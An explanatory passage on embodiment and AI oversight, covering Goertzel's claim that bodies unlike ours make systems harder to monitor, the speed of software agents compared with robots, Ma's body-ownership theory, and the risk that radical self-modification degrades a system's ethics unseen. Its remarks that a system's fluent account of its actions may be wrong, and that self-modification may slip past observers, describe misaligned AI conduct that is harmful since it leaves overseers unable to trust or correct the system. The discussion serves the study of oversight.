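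Researchers could test the two ideas together with four groups of simulated agents. In two groups, an agent that lost its body would be gone for good, and in the other two it would get a new one. Within each pair, the agents in one group would have linked internal states and those in the other wouldn't. If Goertzel is right about bodies, agents with replaceable bodies should share more even without the link, but they should share less if vulnerability is the source of care.

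### Are less human bodies harder to monitor?

In a 2004 essay, Goertzel argued that a learning system with no body would be more alien to people and therefore probably harder to monitor and adjust. He thought people could more easily guide a system whose body was more like their own, because they already have some sense of how embodied beings learn. A mind with sonar, or with wheels instead of legs, would tend to build a different picture of the world. He thought even a system with a humanlike body would be fairly alien, because its mind would work differently.

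He offered no measurements, and language models are an obvious problem for his argument. They have no human body, yet they can answer people's questions in ordinary language. A humanoid trained only to walk looks much more like a person but can't explain why it turned left. Learning from human writing may therefore do more than a humanlike body to make a system's behaviour understandable. But fluent answers can be wrong about why a system acted, so the ease of asking may give people too much confidence.

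A body helps people see what a system is doing. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cross a 30-metre hall, which gives a bystander time to notice and stop it. A software agent could send hundreds of requests in that time without anyone watching. But people may see an action without knowing its purpose. Someone who sees a robot carrying a box can't tell whether it is the right box. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem. Mahler reports that under it, robots with self-evolving behaviour or autonomy should tell their operators what they are going to do and why, in a form the operators can understand.

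In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma suggests that a sense of body ownership could make AI systems safer and their actions easier to explain. Ma distinguishes the conscious feeling that a body is one's own from the practical ability to tell one's body apart from its surroundings, and argues that a machine could have the second without the first. A robot with this ability could record whether a box moved because its own gripper slipped or because someone pushed the box, which would be useful when investigating an accident.

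Ma presents this as a theory and hasn't tested whether it improves safety. People's sense of which body parts are theirs is also easy to mislead. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible fake hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the fake one is theirs. A robot that learned to recognise its body from similar cues might make similar mistakes, such as attributing another robot's movement to its own arm when the two moved in step. Its account of an accident would then need to be checked against footage from an outside camera.

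Monitoring also goes out of date if the system changes. Goertzel, who planned radical self-modification for Novamente, warned that it could make a system's ethics decline rapidly and unpredictably, as well as improve rapidly. If the body stayed the same throughout, observers would see no sign in it that the mind controlling it had changed.
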